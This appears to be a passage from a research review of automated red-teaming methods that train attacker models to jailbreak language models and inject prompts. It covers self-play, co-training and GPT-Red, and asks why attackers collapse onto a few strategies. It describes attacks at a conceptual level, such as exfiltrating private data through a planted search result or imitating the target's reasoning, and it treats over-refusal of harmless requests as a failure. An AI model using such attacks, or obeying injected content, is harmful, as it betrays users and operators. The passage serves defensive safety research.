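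Rewarding the KL divergence between two attackers pushes them apart but doesn't stop either from collapsing to a single kind of attack, so the pair might find only two. The divergence also compares the probabilities of exact texts, so it can be very large for two attackers that use the same trick with different wording. Since KL divergence has no upper limit, it can outweigh the reward for success.

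*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* reports that the two techniques made the prompts from existing reinforcement learning methods more effective and more varied. This result is encouraging, but higher variety scores would mean little if the attackers had mostly learned to reword the same attacks.

### Training the attacker and the target together

Active Attacks patches the target only a few times, whereas co-training patches it continually, and training the target is part of the purpose. In the version by Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, the target earns one reward for resisting attacks and another for answering harmless requests well, so it would lose the second reward if it refused everything.

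In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a single model play both attacker and target. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request to make it harder to handle, and the target answers the rewritten version. Each role can reason before it writes, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

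A judge decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the target's answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker earns points when the target gives a harmful answer, and also when the target refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. The target gets the opposite score. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless, but none for variety.

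The researchers give a theoretical argument for training both sides. Suppose the target scores −1 for an unsafe answer and zero for a refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its score by changing only its own behaviour. If the target answered even one prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the target would always score −1. The target would then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, the target must therefore answer every prompt safely.

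This proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it doesn't cover how varied the attacks are during training. The attacker could cycle between A and B, as in the example with the forgotten patch, without ever reaching an equilibrium.

### What Self-RedTeam found

In the experiments, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embedding similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. Over eight runs with a Llama model with its refusals removed, diversity rose during self-play and fell when the target stayed fixed. The result was the same on 100 seeds held out of training.

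The attacker trained against a fixed target had largely stopped following its seeds. It kept returning to requests about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed's topic, and only about half of its rewrites kept the seed's harmful or harmless character. The diversity measure compares attacks written for different seeds, so an attacker that stays on topic scores well even if it uses one trick throughout. Part of the 17.8% could therefore come from more varied subjects, with no new tricks. Song and colleagues found that changing an attack's goal moves its embedding much further than changing its strategy does.

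Changing the target also wasn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues describe self-play without the private reasoning as the worst at generating varied attacks. They think the reasoning helps the attacker explore. This seems plausible, but they did not report what kinds of attack it added.

Evidence is mixed on whether self-play makes the target safer than ordinary safety training does. In tests from August 2025, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the target on a fixed set of prompts, and included ordinary conversation in both kinds of training. With self-play, all four models failed less often on the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, a public collection. On the DAN jailbreaks, two models did better with self-play and two did worse.

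### Many targets at once

OpenAI used co-training on a far larger scale for GPT-Red, the attacker it built to find prompt injections. GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a varied group of targets. This training uses about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. The tasks include web browsing, email, coding and reading images. GPT-Red can usually change only one piece of what the target reads, such as a search result.

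Before submitting an attack, GPT-Red can test drafts on the target and revise them. An attack that breaks the rules of the task gets no reward. A valid one gets a reward if it achieves the assigned goal, such as making the target send private data elsewhere. For a smaller set of jailbreak tasks, the reward depends on how close the target's answer is to the most harmful one possible. *GPT-Red* describes no reward for diversity.

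In preliminary runs with one target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Training against a fixed target also made collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against unfamiliar targets. OpenAI reports that using many targets, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, made the attacker look for each target's weakness. The paper gives no figures for these findings, which are potentially its most useful for anyone studying mode collapse.

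A small example shows why many targets might help:

| Attack | Success on target 1 | Success on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

An attacker that can't tell the targets apart succeeds 50% of the time on average with A or B and 60% with C, so it collapses onto C. If it can tell them apart, it does best by using A on target 1 and B on target 2. Adding targets therefore doesn't guarantee more variety, because the attacker also needs a way to identify its target, as GPT-Red can with its test queries. Even then, it would use a single attack everywhere if that attack worked 95% of the time on both targets.

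OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks found for each target on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. But an attack can also fail to transfer because the new target is more robust in general. An attacker that had collapsed to one trick per target would also look well adapted in this test.

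The claim that GPT-Red varies its attacks within a single task is based on researchers reading its output, and the published examples aren't enough to confirm or refute it. At least three of the eight randomly chosen examples include text that imitates the target's own reasoning, a strategy that OpenAI found to work on many models. These attacks have different goals and contexts, so their embeddings could be quite different despite the shared strategy.

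A run on a narrower set of tasks gives better evidence that the attacker didn't adapt only to the latest version of the target. OpenAI tested saved versions of the attacker from this run against saved versions of the target. Later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the target, including old ones. An attacker that had forgotten its earlier attacks would probably have done worse on the old targets.

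### Why some co-trained attackers still narrow

Diversity rose during self-play in Liu and colleagues' experiments but fell by more than a third over 24 updates in Tava's three co-training runs. A follow-up experiment makes these results easier to reconcile. Tava trained two attackers from the same starting point, one against a fixed target and the other in co-training. After 12 updates, the attacker with the fixed target had kept 50% of its original spread, and the co-trained one had kept 89%.

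So both teams found more variety with a changing target than with a fixed one. In Tava's experiment, the changes delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The experiment had only one run of each kind, and spread had varied considerably between the earlier runs, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

The same experiment suggests why the delay was temporary. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous batch. Attacks whose nearest match had succeeded were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those whose nearest match had failed, even just after the target had trained on successful attacks. Known attacks still earned reward, so the attacker had little incentive to find different ones.

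Tava's target updates may have been too weak. Each used at most 64 attacks and 32 harmless requests, in about 12 small training steps. Each patch in Active Attacks lasted 200 steps with 1,024 examples per step, roughly 2,000 times as many examples, counting repeats. The models and training methods also differ, so this is only a plausible explanation. Strengthening only the target updates in Tava's setup could test it.

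Active Attacks restarts from an untrained attacker after every patch, while Bullwinkel and colleagues begin co-training with an attacker already trained against a fixed target. If that attacker's range of attacks has already narrowed, even a strong patch may not bring back the ones it has lost. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare this starting point with an untrained attacker.

Several other differences could matter:

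| Method | Targets | Tasks | How the researchers judged diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Attacks | One, patched between rounds | The attacker chooses its own | Harm categories and embeddings |
| Self-RedTeam | One, the same model as the attacker | About 13,000 seed requests | Similarity across different requests |
| GPT-Red | Many | Prompt injection and jailbreaks in many settings | Reading, and transfer between targets |
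| Tava's co-training | One | 96 harmful behaviours | Distance between attacks on the same behaviour |

OpenAI's preliminary runs give some support to the number of targets as an explanation. But Self-RedTeam's diversity rose with a single target, so some kinds of variety don't require many targets. The wider range of tasks may also be an explanation, but this is untested. More tasks make it harder for one attack to work everywhere, but an attacker can reuse a flexible trick, such as a fictional setting, for thousands of different requests.

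The effect of scale is also untested. GPT-Red is a much stronger model than the other attackers and trained for far longer, which might help it invent new attacks or might just as easily lead it to settle on one very good attack. OpenAI's runs with a single target often collapsed, even though the company had strong models to work with.

Tava tested some technical explanations for the narrowing. Neither halving the attacker's learning rate nor the limit on attacks per update made much difference. In every update examined, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Tava concludes that the narrowing probably starts with a reward that depends only on success, but did not change that reward in any run to check.

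The difference in measures would be the easiest to investigate. Liu and colleagues could generate eight attacks for each seed and compare them with one another, as Tava does. If the attacks for each seed become more alike during self-play while the attacks for different seeds spread out, the two results don't conflict. Applying the same measure to GPT-Red would also quantify the diversity of its attacks, which is currently an impression from reading.

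A team that patches the target to make the attacker find new attacks should test each patch by sending the target the attacks from every earlier round, some reworded versions of them and a set of harmless requests. If the old attacks or their rewordings still succeed, the attacker can keep using them. If the target refuses the harmless requests, the patch is too broad, and a falling success rate no longer shows that the attacker has run out of real weaknesses to find.
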